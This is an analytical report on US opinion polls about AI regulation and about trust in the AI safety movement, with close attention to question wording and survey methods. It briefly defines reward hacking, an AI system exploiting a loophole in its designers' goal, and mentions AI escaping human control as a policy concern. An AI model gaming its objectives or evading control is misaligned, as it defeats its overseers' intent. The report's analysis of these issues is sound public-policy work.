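# Is Distrust of the AI Safety Movement Mainly an Elite Phenomenon? What Polls and Surveys Show

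## The claim and how it can be tested

The AI safety movement is a loose network of researchers, advocacy groups, funders and campaigners who work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including the loss of human control over it. Many of them press governments for safety measures, such as mandatory testing, licensing, shutdown requirements or a pause in development, to limit severe harm from the most capable systems. The broad aim is popular. About eight in ten American adults want their government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, as Labow reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). But the people who campaign for it have powerful opponents. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, called them a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose "propaganda money" had turned Americans against the technology, as Roytburg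 reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025).

The poll and the insult are compatible if distrust of the movement is mainly an elite phenomenon. On this view, ordinary people want roughly what the movement wants and hold nothing against it, and the hostility comes from people with influence over AI policy and debate. The idea is hard to test because it combines several claims, and a poll that bears on one may not bear on the others.

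### The movement and its neighbours

"AI safety" has a broad and a narrow sense. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broad sense, which covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whether from a biased hiring tool or a system that escapes control. They acknowledge that people in the field often use the term more narrowly, for catastrophic risks from future systems. The movement discussed here is the one concerned with those catastrophic risks. A respondent who tells a pollster that AI safety matters may be thinking of deepfakes or a child's chatbot, so the answer is weak evidence of sympathy with the movement.

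The narrow tradition grew out of arguments by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, that a machine far more capable than humans could escape their control with fatal results. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe how a later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned those worries into a technical agenda on problems such as reward hacking, where a system exploits a loophole in the goal its designers gave it. A community formed around this work, largely outside universities. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which is sharply critical of the movement, describes researchers who share methods, many of their funders, and a commitment to averting long-term and catastrophic risk. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which draws on an ethnography of the community, notes that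 it relies heavily on trust and reputation and that a fairly small group has outsized influence on policy. Courting the general public is a newer strategy. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that safety advocates have begun working with online video creators, after a decade in which wealthy technology donors gave hundreds of millions of dollars to nonprofits.

Much of that money and many of the staff came from effective altruism (EA), a philosophy and community that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Its introductory web page, *Find the best ways to help others*, lists policies to make AI safer among its achievements, along with saving human lives and freeing hens from cages. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded EA. Some members went on to adopt longtermism, which Roytburg describes as the idea that preventing disasters such as pandemics, nuclear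 war or rogue AI should take priority over short-term causes. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest donor.

Two billion-dollar figures circulate about this funding, and they measure different things. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic whose research Sacks relied on, estimates that a small circle of EA donors has spent more than $1 billion over the years on existential risk from AI. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation gave over $1 billion in a single year across all its causes.

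EA and the AI safety movement overlap, but they are not the same. The protest group Stop AI wants to halt AI altogether. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, a Stop AI protester jumped on stage at an EA conference to abuse a speaker with ties to the AI company Anthropic. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that effective altruists have grown too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead. Some people distrust EA because they take the danger of AI seriously, so a survey question about EA is a poor substitute for one about the AI safety movement.

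The AI ethics camp is a separate community with its own conferences. Its scholars stress present harms, such as bias and surveillance, and trace them more to institutions and historical inequality than to badly specified goals. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the camp's momentum to when AI systems in everyday use began to cause visible, documented harm. Some members make what Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, that because money, talent and attention are finite, focusing on improbable but enormous future disasters diverts them from people AI is harming now, often in marginalised groups. Critics of AI ethics complain in turn that its recommendations are too vague for an engineer to implement.

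The AI safety and AI ethics camps mostly keep apart. Across 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one camp. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model score some 3,500 papers for how far each one engaged with the other side's concerns. The model placed 95.4% of them under "disengagement" and only 32 under "radical confrontation", meaning active efforts to discredit the other side. Confrontation was more common in ethics papers than in safety papers. Disengagement is hard to interpret, though, because a scholar who never cites the other camp may respect it, despise it or never think about it. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, divides the wider debate among many competing factions, not just two.

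### The argument in steps

Written out, the claim about elites has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Most people want safety measures.
2. People who want safety measures do not distrust the movement that proposes them.
3. Many academics, journalists and policymakers do distrust it.
4. They distrust it more than the public does, and because of their position, not their sex, age or education.

Conclusion: the trust deficit is mainly an elite phenomenon.

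The trust deficit is a lack of confidence in the movement's motives, judgement or honesty. An elite here is a person with unusual influence over AI policy or debate. The four elite groups are AI researchers, other academics, journalists, and policymakers with their staff. They should be examined separately because they have different information and different reasons for suspicion. Many of the movement's own members are AI researchers and some advise governments, so part of the dispute is among elites.

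Premise 2 is more important than its wording suggests, because it connects polls on testing or licensing to a conclusion about trust. Without it, those polls are evidence only of people's views on testing or licensing. The phrase "do not distrust" also covers both people who have confidence in the movement and people who have never heard of it.

"Mainly" also needs a definition. The claim makes sense only if it means that the rate of distrust is markedly higher among elites than among the public. Elites are so few that if 40% of them distrusted the movement and only 10% of everyone else did, the great majority of distrustful people would still be ordinary citizens.

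Premise 4 requires comparing similar people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of men and 10% of women distrust the movement, whatever their jobs. In a public that is half male, the overall figure is 20%. Among policymakers who are 80% male, it is 26%. The six-point gap comes entirely from the larger share of men among policymakers, not from holding office. Removing this composition effect means comparing male policymakers with other men, and doing the same for age and education. The comparison also needs a matched question, meaning one put to both groups in the same words.

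### Disagreement, opposition and distrust

People who seem hostile to the movement may disagree about the risk, oppose a rule, or distrust the people who propose it. Any of these can occur without the others.

An actuary might think the chance of an AI catastrophe is negligible but still favour mandatory testing as an inexpensive precaution, and regard the campaigners as careful and honest but mistaken. The owner of a small software firm might fear AI and think well of the campaigners, but oppose licensing because only the largest companies could afford a licence. A union organiser might also fear losing control of AI and want a law requiring an off switch, but not trust the movement at all because she believes its donors hope to profit from AI companies.

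A poll on the size of the danger would identify only the actuary as a dissenter, and a poll on licensing would identify only the firm's owner. Both would wrongly count the union organiser as a supporter of the movement.

Testing the claim takes a question about trust itself. Survey researchers call trust a construct, an abstract quality that they cannot observe directly and have to measure through indicators. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) give the example of questions about another party's reliability, integrity or competence. Answers to these questions can differ, since a respondent may think the movement is sincere but incompetent.

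### Reading the polls

How much a poll can establish depends on who answered it and what they were asked. A probability panel is a standing pool of respondents whom a survey organisation recruited at random from the population. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, used its probability panel, AmeriSpeak, to interview 2,140 adults for the poll on human control of AI. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, and the pollster weights their answers afterwards to make the sample resemble the population. If too few young men without degrees took part, for example, the pollster counts the answers of those who did more heavily. Weighting can correct an imbalance in age or education, but it can do much less about traits that nobody recorded, and people who sign up for online surveys may well feel differently about technology than other people do.

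The margin of error measures the uncertainty that comes from chance in drawing a random sample. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a percentage near 50, the usual margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), or roughly one divided by the square root of *n*. If the pollster repeated the survey many times, about 95 in 100 results would fall within that distance of the true figure. With 2,000 people the formula gives 2.2 percentage points, which is the margin in the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey from a nonprofit that belongs to the movement. Labow reports a wider margin, 2.9 points, for a slightly larger sample. A simple random sample of only about 1,140 people would have the same margin, so NORC's figure probably allows for the extra uncertainty that weighting adds. A smaller stated margin therefore doesn't prove that a survey is better.

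Margins of error widen quickly as samples get smaller, which is a particular problem in surveys of elites. A random sample of 100 legislative aides has a margin of nearly 10 points, and the margin on the difference between two groups is larger than the margin on either one. These margins don't include errors caused by question wording.

Some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them, out of politeness or to get the interview over with, so agree/disagree questions inflate support for whatever the statement asserts. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which 71% of respondents worldwide disagreed that "AI regulation is not needed". The tendency to agree would have lowered that figure, so it cannot explain the majority.

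A forced-choice question makes respondents pick between two stated options. The same review describes a similar question, in which a pollster gave American voters arguments for international and for national regulation of AI. Of those voters, 41% preferred international regulation, 24% preferred national, and about a third chose neither. The format removes the advantage of "yes", but the result then depends on how persuasively the pollster words each side. A balanced scale is a plainer alternative. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asks whether the government has done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, and also accepts "not sure".

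That last option matters because some people have no settled opinion but will give one if asked. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* found that 63% of adults said "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace", 2% "too slowly" and 16% "not sure". NORC's September poll left almost nobody undecided. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports 64% for too fast, 27% for about right and 8% for too slow. The share answering "too fast" is nearly the same in both polls, but the other two answers together are 14 points higher in NORC's, close to the size of Pew's undecided group. The surveys were seven months apart and used different panels, so the match may be a coincidence, but it is what we would expect if people without a view choose among the remaining answers when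 "not sure" is missing. The risk is greater when the subject is obscure. A poll about trust in a particular advocacy group can produce a plausible percentage from respondents who had never heard of the group before the question.

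## How worried people are and how much weight they give it

Pollsters measure concern about AI more often than any other attitude toward it, but the term is loose. It covers anyone who tells a pollster that they expect AI to do harm or feel uneasy about it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 80% of American adults were concerned in March 2026, with 38% "very concerned" and 42% "somewhat". The question doesn't measure how often they worry.

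Fewer people worry about AI daily than in general, because daily worry has to affect a person's own life. The Quinnipiac poll's closest measure is a question for people with jobs. Only 30% of them were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, and 48% were not concerned at all, although 70% of all adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities in general.

Belief in a specific catastrophe is different again, because it is a judgement about how likely an event is. Polls often measure it indirectly. YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 American citizens to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. Somebody who thinks extinction has a one-in-a-million chance of happening can still choose nuclear war, or AI, as the most likely cause.

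Priority is the weight a person gives an issue relative to others, for instance when voting. Most of the evidence from the 2026 midterm elections suggests that many people are very concerned about AI but give it almost no weight.

### The September 2026 poll

The AP-NORC poll of 24–28 September is the best recent measure of concern because it surveyed 2,140 people from a probability panel. Labow reports that 64% of respondents think AI is developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. AP-NORC (2026) gives margins of error of 4.3 points for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans, counting people who lean toward a party. The 22-point gap between the parties is far larger than its own margin of error, which is about √(4.3² + 4.7²), or 6.4 points. It is less certain that a majority of Republicans shares the worry, because 54% minus the 4.7-point margin is just under half.

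The parties are closer on what government should do. About eight in ten adults say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Ortutay and Sanders report a similar share for protecting workers. Most also give that rating to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. About half give it to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Respondents had little confidence in politicians to pursue these goals, with 31% approving of President Trump's handling of AI and 39% trusting neither party to do a good job.

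Respondents didn't have to choose between growth and control. They could rate every one of these goals as very important, and many evidently did. "Human control" is also a broad phrase that could mean preventing a superintelligent system from escaping or having a person read your loan application. Many people want the second. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, which reports on a survey from the summer of 2026, found that fewer than one in ten adults would let AI make unsupervised final decisions on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. The AP-NORC result is compatible with widespread fear of losing control of AI, but it doesn't establish it.

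Concern also differs by sex and, to a lesser extent, by education. In the Quinnipiac poll, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned. People with and without a four-year degree were about equally likely to be very concerned (39% and 38%), though graduates were more likely to be somewhat concerned. A mostly male group of officials would probably seem less concerned than the public on this question simply because more of its members are men.

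Results by age are inconsistent, so no single poll is a firm basis for a conclusion. Ortutay and Sanders report more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* describes a poll with the opposite pattern, in which 79% of people aged 65 and over said AI was advancing too quickly, more than in any other age group. Quinnipiac found that nearly the same share of Generation Z and baby boomers were very concerned.

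### Whether concern is rising

How worried people appear depends on the question asked and the year the comparison starts. Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, tracks whether people think AI does more harm than good to society. Quinnipiac asks about harm and good in people's day-to-day lives, and Rutgers asks about emotions.

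| Survey | Answer | Earlier results | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 50% (2025) | 52% |
| Gallup | More harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% |
| Quinnipiac University | More harm than good in daily life | 44% (2025) | 55% |
| Rutgers | Angry about AI | 19% (late 2024) | 30% |
| Pew Research Center | Fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% (2024) | 71% |
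| Gallup | Fewer jobs over 10 years | 73% (2025) | 79% |
| Quinnipiac University | Fewer job opportunities | 56% (2025) | 70% |

In Pew's series, concern jumped between December 2022 and August 2023, in the months after ChatGPT's release, and has barely moved since. In Gallup's, concern fell and then returned to its 2023 level, so the series shows a sharp rise since 2025 but no net change since 2023. Quinnipiac's 11-point rise is too large to attribute to sampling error, but it is based on only two polls.

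Gallup found that 39% of people think AI does more harm than good and Quinnipiac found 55%, but the different answer options make the gap look larger than it is. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did, while Quinnipiac's respondents had to pick a side or decline to answer. Among those who picked a side, Gallup's respondents were more negative, dividing 39% to 9%, or about four to one, compared with 55% to 34% in the Quinnipiac poll. Some of that difference may reflect the subject of the question, since a person can think AI is bad for society but useful at home. Still, the effect of the answer options is a reason not to quote the 55% as proof that most Americans have turned against AI.

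The Rutgers figures need more caution. The survey drew 5,154 adults from an opt-in panel between 5 July and 1 August, and a change in who volunteered could account for part of the rise in anger. Half of the respondents said they were worried, including 48% of those who use AI daily, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation for worry. *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reports that the share of people who say AI makes them feel worried has instead fallen over three years, to around four in ten. The voters in that research split almost evenly on whether AI would be more helpful (42%) or more harmful (39%).

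In the Rutgers surveys, overall confidence that AI will act in the public interest stayed at about 46%, but it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans.

Expectations about jobs are the exception. All three surveys that track them show more pessimism in 2026 than before, though they use different wordings and time horizons.

### What people fear

Jobs also come up when people describe their worries in their own words. In an interview for the AP's story on the September poll, Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, named job losses as his first concern, including the loss of his own, and imagined self-driving trucks on the interstate day and night. He also brought up *The Terminator*, the film "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, worried about children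 and privacy. Kelly Opp, a retirement-age Republican in New Mexico, thought AI might make people lazy and weaken personal connections, but the speed of development didn't bother her. We can't tell from three interviews how common these views are, but they do show that someone can fear killer machines and still worry more about work.

Suspicion of AI companies is part of the fear about jobs. In a May 2026 poll by CBS News (2026), 78% of adults said AI companies and developers were trying to encourage the replacement of human workers, and the same share thought the companies wanted more power for themselves. But 71% also thought they were trying to bring about scientific and medical advances, so this suspicion falls well short of a belief that the industry is simply malign.

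Misinformation is a more ordinary experience. In the Quinnipiac poll, 42% of adults were not confident they could tell a real video from an AI fake, and 28% said they had shared a video and later learned it was AI-generated.

Energy costs come into politics mostly through data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. Quinnipiac found that adults opposed an AI data center in their own community by 65% to 24%. Of the opponents, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. Those were the only reasons listed, so the poll didn't measure how many people objected because they thought AI might end up killing everyone.

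Worry about losing control of AI is harder to measure separately. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of respondents agreed that the use of AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 59.4% agreed that it would cross boundaries that should not be crossed. People could agree with either statement because they fear a system escaping its makers or because they fear a botched medical study. The same respondents were more likely to agree that AI would make life better for the average person (45.4%) than worse (34.9%), which is hard to reconcile with a widespread expectation of catastrophe.

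Asking people to choose between the fears is more informative. The Foundation for American Innovation asked voters whether they worried more about AI disrupting the economy or about AI falling out of human control, and they leaned toward the economy. Many people will therefore endorse the AI safety movement's central worry when they hear it, but it seems to come second to a worry about work. This matters for the claim about elites because a campaigner who cites public concern as support for preventing loss of control is partly relying on people who are mainly thinking about their wages.

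### How AI ranks against other issues

Two common ways to measure priority are to ask people to rate the importance of each issue separately and to ask them to rank issues against each other. Many issues can get high ratings at once. In *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, Hartig (2026) reports that 84% of registered voters told Pew the economy was very important to their midterm vote, and clear majorities in both parties said the same of the future of democracy. Fewer issues can place high in a ranking, and AI does poorly in rankings.

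The largest survey to rank issues is the election-day poll of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states described in PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). About four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That left roughly three in ten for all other issues, including health care, immigration, foreign policy and AI.

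Rasmussen Reports' *Midterms 2026* (2026) gives a finer breakdown of likely midterm voters' top issues: the economy 48%, immigration 17%, health care 11% and national security 9%, followed by education, taxes, climate change and energy policy at between 4% and 1% each. AI isn't listed. The eight issues add up to 95%, so at most about one voter in twenty could have had AI as a top issue. If the pollster never offered AI as an answer, though, this figure reflects the questionnaire more than voters' priorities.

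Other polls taken before the vote rank the same issues highest. In late October, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported a Gallup survey in which voters' top priorities were the economy, health care and the war with Iran. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an AP-NORC survey that did compare AI with other issues, in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI. *Economic issues are driving voter choice in 2026 midterms* (Butler, 2026) reported a July Pew survey of 3,554 adults, in which most voters wanted to hear congressional candidates talk about prices and affordability.

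Data centers complicate this picture. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that they were a major factor for over half of midterm voters, though not the most important issue, and that large majorities opposed having one built in their community. In Ohio, where data centers were an issue in the Senate race, voters who opposed a local one backed the Democratic winner, Sherrod Brown (CBS News, 2026). So an issue connected with AI can matter in elections, but this one mattered as a local issue tied to electricity bills, and it's doubtful how much of that concern carries over to rules for the most capable systems.

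It's also unclear how many votes the issue changed. Most voters who opposed data centers chose Democrats, but many of them would have done so anyway in a year when voters were unhappy about the economy under a Republican president. Most Republicans also opposed a data center in their area, but they still voted mostly for Republican candidates. They are probably the clearest example in the midterm evidence of people who held a view about AI but voted based on other issues.

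### A voter who ranks AI fifteenth

A voter might tell a pollster that AI is dangerous but rank it fifteenth among the issues facing the country, behind prices, health care and immigration. What should her congressman conclude from her answers when he votes on a bill that would require safety tests for the most capable AI systems?

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the voter divides 100 points of importance among the issues, giving 30 to prices and 1 to AI. The congressman supports the bill and his opponent rejects it, so he gains the 1 point for AI. But if she thinks his opponent is better on prices by just a tenth of the points for that issue, the opponent gains 3 points and leads. AI decides her vote only if she rates the two candidates almost equally on everything else.

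He can infer, then, that she is unlikely to punish him for either supporting or opposing the bill. Her opinion leaves him free to follow his own judgement, or that of his party, his donors or anyone else pressing him.

He can't infer from her ranking that she doesn't care, because ranks are relative. An issue in fifteenth place may still seem serious to someone who thinks the country has fifteen serious problems. He also can't infer from her answer about danger that she would accept a cost. The tests could make the products she uses more expensive, and she ranks prices first. Her answer doesn't show how she would weigh the danger against higher prices.

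He would also be rash to assume that AI will stay in fifteenth place, since a nearby data center, a layoff or a serious accident might move it up. The 2026 primaries tested whether a campaign could do the same.

Generalising from her to the whole district would also be a mistake, because an average rank of fifteenth can include a small group of voters who put AI first. If 3% of the electorate voted on AI alone and split two to one in favour of the bill, its supporters would gain a net advantage of one percentage point. That is enough to decide a very close race, but not most others.

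Senior congressional staff also appear to expect voters to give AI little weight. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them in April which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Inflation and the cost of living were named by 93%, health care by 37%, immigration by 18%, and AI and data centers together by 6%. Given what happened with data centers in November, the staff may have underestimated the issue, though an issue can much more easily be a major factor for a voter than one of the top three.

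Her answers are even weaker evidence of what she thinks of the AI safety movement, because someone who seldom thinks about AI has had little reason to form an opinion of the people who campaign about it.

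## Support for safety measures and how wording changes it

When pollsters ask about regulating AI, most people say they favour it, though some may seldom think about AI. These answers are the main evidence for premise 1, that most people want safety measures. But organisations with a stake in the result wrote many of the questions, and changing the wording can turn majority support for a policy into majority opposition.

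### Polls from outside the movement

The most plainly worded question comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults from a probability panel. In February and March, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. When the center interviewed mostly the same people again in June and July, 68% said too little, a change well within the margin of error. Views on regulation held steady even as opposition to a local data center rose from 49% to 61%. In the spring, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said too little. Some of that gap may reflect opinions of the Trump administration, because the question is about what "the government" has done.

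An answer of "too little" doesn't show how much more people want. When YouGov surveyed 1,099 American citizens at the start of April 2026, 48% wanted AI to be much more regulated and 27% somewhat more. In an academic survey described in the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 58% agreed that the government should regulate AI strictly. So roughly half the public, or slightly more, wants a lot of regulation, and others want some.

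In a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit concerned with American technological competitiveness, Gallup asked people to choose between rules for AI and faster development. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 80% thought the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. The wording probably contributed to this margin in two ways. "Maintain" implies that rules already exist, so respondents could support them without asking for anything new. Gallup also paired safety with data security, so the 80% includes people who mainly worry about their personal information.

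The highest figures come from *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a report by the polling company Verasight on 1,690 adults surveyed in June. Of these, 89% supported making companies publish the safety-test results for their most powerful systems, 89% supported independent review before deployment, and 80% supported giving the federal government power to block a system found to pose a risk. Strong support was lower, at 55%, 53% and 45% respectively. The four answers to the disclosure question add up to 100% and don't include "not sure", so some of the 89% probably had no opinion. Verasight did accept "not sure" when it asked who should have the final say in safety disputes, and 35% chose it.

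Fox News (2026) found similar views in May 2026 when it interviewed 1,002 registered voters drawn at random from a national voter file. By 80% to 19%, they thought AI regulation should put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation. That wording makes it hard to choose innovation, because few people want to oppose the public interest, and a keen supporter of AI might say that innovation serves it. A more useful result is that 77% called it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation, although people can call any number of issues urgent.

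Americans are divided about regulation in general, so these majorities don't simply reflect a liking for it. In Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), 2,257 likely voters answered two nearly parallel questions. On business in general, 45% worried that the government would regulate too much and 44% that it wouldn't regulate enough. On AI, 21% worried about too much regulation and 68% about not enough. Among Republicans, 61% worried about too much regulation of business, while 62% worried about too little regulation of AI. Demand Progress is an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, but that can't easily explain why the same people answered the two questions so differently. Verasight also found that a larger share of people wanted significant regulation of AI than of any other industry in its survey except pharmaceuticals.

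These polls strongly suggest that most Americans want more rules for AI. They are weaker evidence of support for the specific rules the AI safety movement wants, because few questions mention the most capable systems and none mentions loss of control. The main source of the questions that do mention those systems is an organisation that belongs to the movement.

### Eight ways of asking about oversight

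The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is a research and polling group that campaigns for regulation to prevent catastrophic harm from AI. In describing its purpose, it said the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion". Because AIPI aims to shape opinion, the wording of its polls deserves scrutiny. AIPI publishes every question, so readers can easily check it.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels, conducted on 10 and 11 June. The institute asked them about federal oversight in eight ways. The full wording is in its *AI Toplines* (2026).

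| Question | For oversight | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| A bill requiring safety tests before release | 71% | 13% |
| More focus on safety review, or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review similar to that for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
| Required review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
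| Government-led standards, or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% |

A majority favors oversight every time, by at least five to two, which is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one phrase. The 19-point range is partly due to differences between the policies as well as the wording. A bill that forces companies to test their models differs from an arrangement in which companies let government experts test them.

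The share against oversight varies more regularly with the alternative offered. It is 8% when the alternative is no regulation, with users alone responsible for anything illegal, and between 20% and 24% when the alternative is light-touch oversight, voluntary review or standards that companies write for themselves. The 65% to 22% result for required over voluntary review is a better guide to the argument in Washington than the 78% to 8% result for oversight over no regulation, because few people in that debate defend having no regulation, while many defend the other alternatives.

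AIPI writes that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", which is true of some items but not of the 78% result. The questions on testing, for instance, include critics' warnings about slower innovation and too much government influence. The question behind the 78% result describes both mandatory standards and no regulation, but it includes no argument against standards, such as cost, delay or the advantage to China.

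In the same survey, 86% agreed that there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, and 84% agreed with a statement that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should address it. Both questions use the agree/disagree format, which inflates support. The second also combines a factual claim with a demand, so a respondent who doubts the risk but wouldn't mind Congress looking into it cannot answer accurately.

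AIPI also slightly overstates the agreement between the parties. One of its charts is titled "Among Republicans, every oversight measure tested clears 65%", but in the full results, 61% of Republicans chose government-led standards over company-led ones, and 49% supported working with other countries on shared safety standards. Most Republicans do still favour most of the measures.

The panel is probably a smaller problem than the wording. AIPI reports that in 2023 it had YouGov repeat some of its questions word for word and got similar results. Biased wording would skew both polls in the same way, so the comparison is reassuring only about the choice of respondents.

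### A ban that wins and loses

The most instructive part of the AIPI survey is a set of three questions about the same three policies. The first policy is no regulation. The second is mandatory standards, under which the most advanced models would need guardrails against extreme risks, including the making of bioweapons and escape from human control. The third is a temporary ban on building systems more powerful than today's, until research proves that they would be safe. AIPI offered the policies two at a time:

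- Mandatory standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%.
- The ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%.
- Mandatory standards beat the ban by 66% to 21%.

Support for a ban on more powerful AI fell from 63% in the second pairing to 21% in the third because the alternative changed, though the wording of the ban was almost identical. A newspaper could accurately report either figure as the share of voters who would choose a ban. At least two-thirds of the voters who chose the ban in the second pairing did not choose it in the third.

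This matters for any report that a majority supports a ban or a pause. The question "do you support a pause?" doesn't specify the alternative, so respondents have to imagine one. Those who imagine companies doing as they like have a reason to say yes, while those who imagine a system of government testing have a reason to say no. We therefore can't tell from the percentage how much is support for a pause and how much is dislike of the present situation. AIPI interprets its own result as a refusal of the unregulated option more than a call for prohibition.

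Support for banning data centers also depended on the alternative offered. Voters preferred banning new ones from their community to allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% to 21%. When AIPI instead offered data centers with guardrails and job protections as the alternative, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the alternative.

Choosing standards over a ban doesn't mean that voters reject strict measures. The standards option is attractive partly because it promises the benefit of a ban without banning anything. Companies would have to build in guardrails that stop AI from evading human control, but AIPI describes keeping AI under human control as an unsolved problem in its own report. If nobody knows how to build such guardrails, enforcing the requirement would mean keeping the models off the market, much as a ban would. Voters who chose standards may have assumed that the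 guardrails exist.

Another question in the survey supports this reading. Respondents agreed by 82% to 8% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. This is a more gently worded conditional ban. It differs from the ban in the three pairings because "smarter than humans" is a higher threshold than "more powerful than those currently in existence", and "should not" is weaker than "illegal". Even so, AIPI recorded 82%, 63% and 21% support for closely related ideas among the same respondents. Most voters seem to accept that proof of safety should come first, but it is much less clear whether they would accept the consequences.

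### Rival polls on state laws

Sponsored polls disagree most directly about preemption, a federal law or order that stops US states from making their own AI rules. TechNet, an association of technology executives that wants a single national policy, hired Morning Consult to survey 1,978 registered voters from 22 to 24 November 2025. Demand Progress, which opposes preemption, ran its survey on 24 and 25 November. Each poll found a majority for its sponsor's position, although public opinion can't have changed much between the two.

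In TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (November 2025), which had no undecided option, 71% preferred a single national development policy for AI to "50 individual states mandating their own development policies". Respondents then read a series of statements, nearly all in favour of a national standard, on topics such as competition with China and the difficulties of startups. When Morning Consult asked the question again, support rose to 75%, the figure TechNet put at the top of its findings. An earlier version, in TechNet's *New Poll* (2025), had produced 76%. The one-sided statements added only four points, so most of the support came from the choice the question offered.

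That choice doesn't measure support for preemption. A voter who wants Congress to pass a strict AI law would pick the national policy, and so would one who wants a weak law. The question also doesn't mention stopping states from adding their own rules, and 70% agreed in the same survey that national standards "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents". TechNet also changed the meaning of one question when it summarised the results. Respondents had agreed that state and local authorities should not set *national security* standards for AI, but TechNet reported that they believed these authorities should not set *security* standards, which is a much broader claim.

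Demand Progress told likely voters about a bill that would prevent states from passing their own AI laws and offered two views of it. Respondents thought states should be allowed to pass such laws, by 52% to 35%. Later in the survey, 53% preferred a national minimum that states could add to, and 34% preferred a single national standard with no additions. Republicans preferred the single standard, by 46% to 38%. Only 1,529 people answered this later question, down from 2,257, which suggests that many had given up on the survey.

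Both sponsors also primed respondents before the main question. TechNet asked whether China might be winning the AI race. Demand Progress asked whether respondents trusted technology companies with safety and whether those companies had too much influence over policy. Neither sponsor randomized the question order, so the size of the priming effect is unknown.

Other opponents of preemption got larger margins. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3 to 1 Margin*, a YouGov survey of 763 voters, 55% opposed a proposal in Congress to block state regulation of AI, 18% supported it and 27% were unsure. In Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, 70% said Congress should not stop states from regulating AI, but the question itself included a reason to say so, that stopping them could roll back protections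 for children online. Some opponents have also chosen their respondents for effect. Tech Oversight (2026) released polls from the home districts of the two main sponsors of a preemption bill.

| Source | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
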